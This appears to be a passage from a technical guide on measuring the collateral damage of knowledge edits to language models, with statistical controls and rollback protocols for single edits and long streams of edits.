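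Running the unedited model again measures the bias directly. Researchers can use one run to choose the questions and another to set the baseline. If the unedited model scores 89% on the second run and the edited model scores 87%, the estimated damage is two points, rather than the 13 points measured from the first run's 100%. When a model always takes its most probable token, a rerun will repeat most of its guesses, so a better control is to disturb the weights slightly. Anand did this by adding random noise of the same size as the edit to the same layers.

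Another option is to keep only questions that the model repeatedly answers correctly. For Qwen, Anand kept the 174 of 500 questions that the unedited model answered confidently and correctly under three different prompts. This excludes most lucky guesses, but also facts that the model recalls less reliably, which an edit may be most likely to destroy.

Perplexity on a fixed text involves no guessing, but it can have a similar bias. If the model has just trained on that text, as in the GRACE experiment, almost any disturbance to the model will raise its perplexity.

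### Tuning on the test and testing too late

An editor's settings can also fit the test set by luck. Suppose researchers try 20 settings that all do the same amount of harm, and each changes 60 of 1,000 answers. If the errors are independent, the best setting will look about 1.4 points better than it is. Scoring the chosen setting on new questions removes this advantage.

In *Kolpona*, Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026) rewrote individual neurons to fix a model's mistakes in chip-design code. They kept an edit only if it fixed more practice tasks than it broke, counting only tasks they had not used to build it. One round of edits targeted a fault they had noticed in the benchmark results, so they describe the later benchmark scores as "test-informed". They then confirmed the last two rounds on 10,824 practice problems, where the gain was 1.3 points ($p$ = 0.008).

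Testing only at the end of a stream of edits also hides how the damage developed. The retain rates of Huang and colleagues compare the final model with the original, so they don't show when the damage began. Their record of edit success covers the whole stream and shows that MEND worked for the first few edits and then stopped producing valid ones. A model can also break and then partly recover, as LLaMA-2-7B did on CommonsenseQA in the experiments of Lin, Beigi and colleagues. A final test would miss the period when users had a broken model.

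Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of six tests at the 5% level, where the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 26%. At that level, a stream with 100 checks would produce about five false alarms on average.

### A protocol for one edit

The following procedure would be reasonable for the edit about the British prime minister. Its cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so researchers should fix them before seeing any results.

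1. Collect 1,000 upstream questions across many topics, including ones the model gets wrong. Add 200 questions close to the edit whose answers should stay the same, such as who was prime minister in 2017, and 50 sentences of ordinary text. Choose the 200 with one run of the unedited model, then run it again on everything for a baseline.
2. Edit a copy of the model. Check that it gives the new answer, then measure the size of the weight change and the perplexity of the 50 sentences. Discard the copy if perplexity rises by more than 10% or if the weight change is more than ten times its usual size. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows how obvious a collapse can be. A ROME edit that moved China to Antarctica raised perplexity 50-fold, and the size of the weight change was a thousand times outside its normal range.
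3. Count losses and gains on the upstream questions. Roll back if McNemar's test gives a $p$ below 0.05, or if the 90% interval includes a fall of more than two points.
4. Ask each lost question from the set of 200 three more times. Roll back if the model keeps getting more than two of them wrong.
5. Read the lost answers and some longer outputs, since a model can pass short-answer tests after it has stopped writing coherently.

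Suppose the edited model loses nine upstream answers and gains eight, while a rerun of the unedited model loses seven and gains six. The edited model's net fall is 0.1 points, and the 90% interval extends to a fall of 0.8 points, so the edit passes the upstream test. But if the edited model also keeps getting nine of the 200 nearby questions wrong, the edit fails overall and the researchers roll it back. If they try again with other settings, they need new nearby questions, because the old ones influenced the choice of settings.

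The scoring rules must stay the same throughout. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from a model's output, the model's score on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### A protocol for a stream of edits

In a stream of 10,000 edits, tests that need little compute can run after every edit and more demanding ones less often. Each check on the upstream questions and benchmarks should compare the edited model with the original, because losses too small to notice between consecutive checks can add up.

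| When | What to test | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| After each edit | The new answer, the size of the weight change, perplexity on 50 sentences | Undo the edit if it fails, if perplexity jumps by more than 10%, or if the weight change is over ten times its usual size |
| Every 100 edits | 1,000 upstream questions, one nearby question per new edit, a sample of earlier edits | If $p$ is below 0.05 on the upstream questions, test 1,000 reserve questions; roll back if $p$ is below 0.01 there, or if more than two nearby or earlier answers stay wrong |
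| Every 1,000 edits | General benchmarks, including one that requires written answers | Roll back if the fall on any benchmark exceeds two points and a second run confirms it |
| At the end | A final set that nobody has used before | Report the result without further tuning |

For the nearby questions, researchers can follow Thede and colleagues, who pair each changed fact with one that has a similar subject and relation but a different answer. With the reserve questions, if the edits do no net harm, the upstream checks have at most about a 5% chance of causing a mistaken rollback over the whole stream, because $100\times0.05\times0.01=0.05$.

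A rollback returns the model to the last saved version that passed. If one of the next 100 edits did the damage, researchers can find it in about seven tests by repeatedly halving the range. They can then leave it out and reapply the others.

If the damage built up gradually, removing one edit won't help. Huang and colleagues suggest using their editor for immediate corrections, then occasionally fine-tuning the original model on all the accumulated mistakes and removing the added neurons. With an editor like MEMIT, researchers could instead apply all the edits to the original weights in one batch, which still worked at 10,000 edits in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Either way, researchers need to rerun the full set of tests on the rebuilt model.
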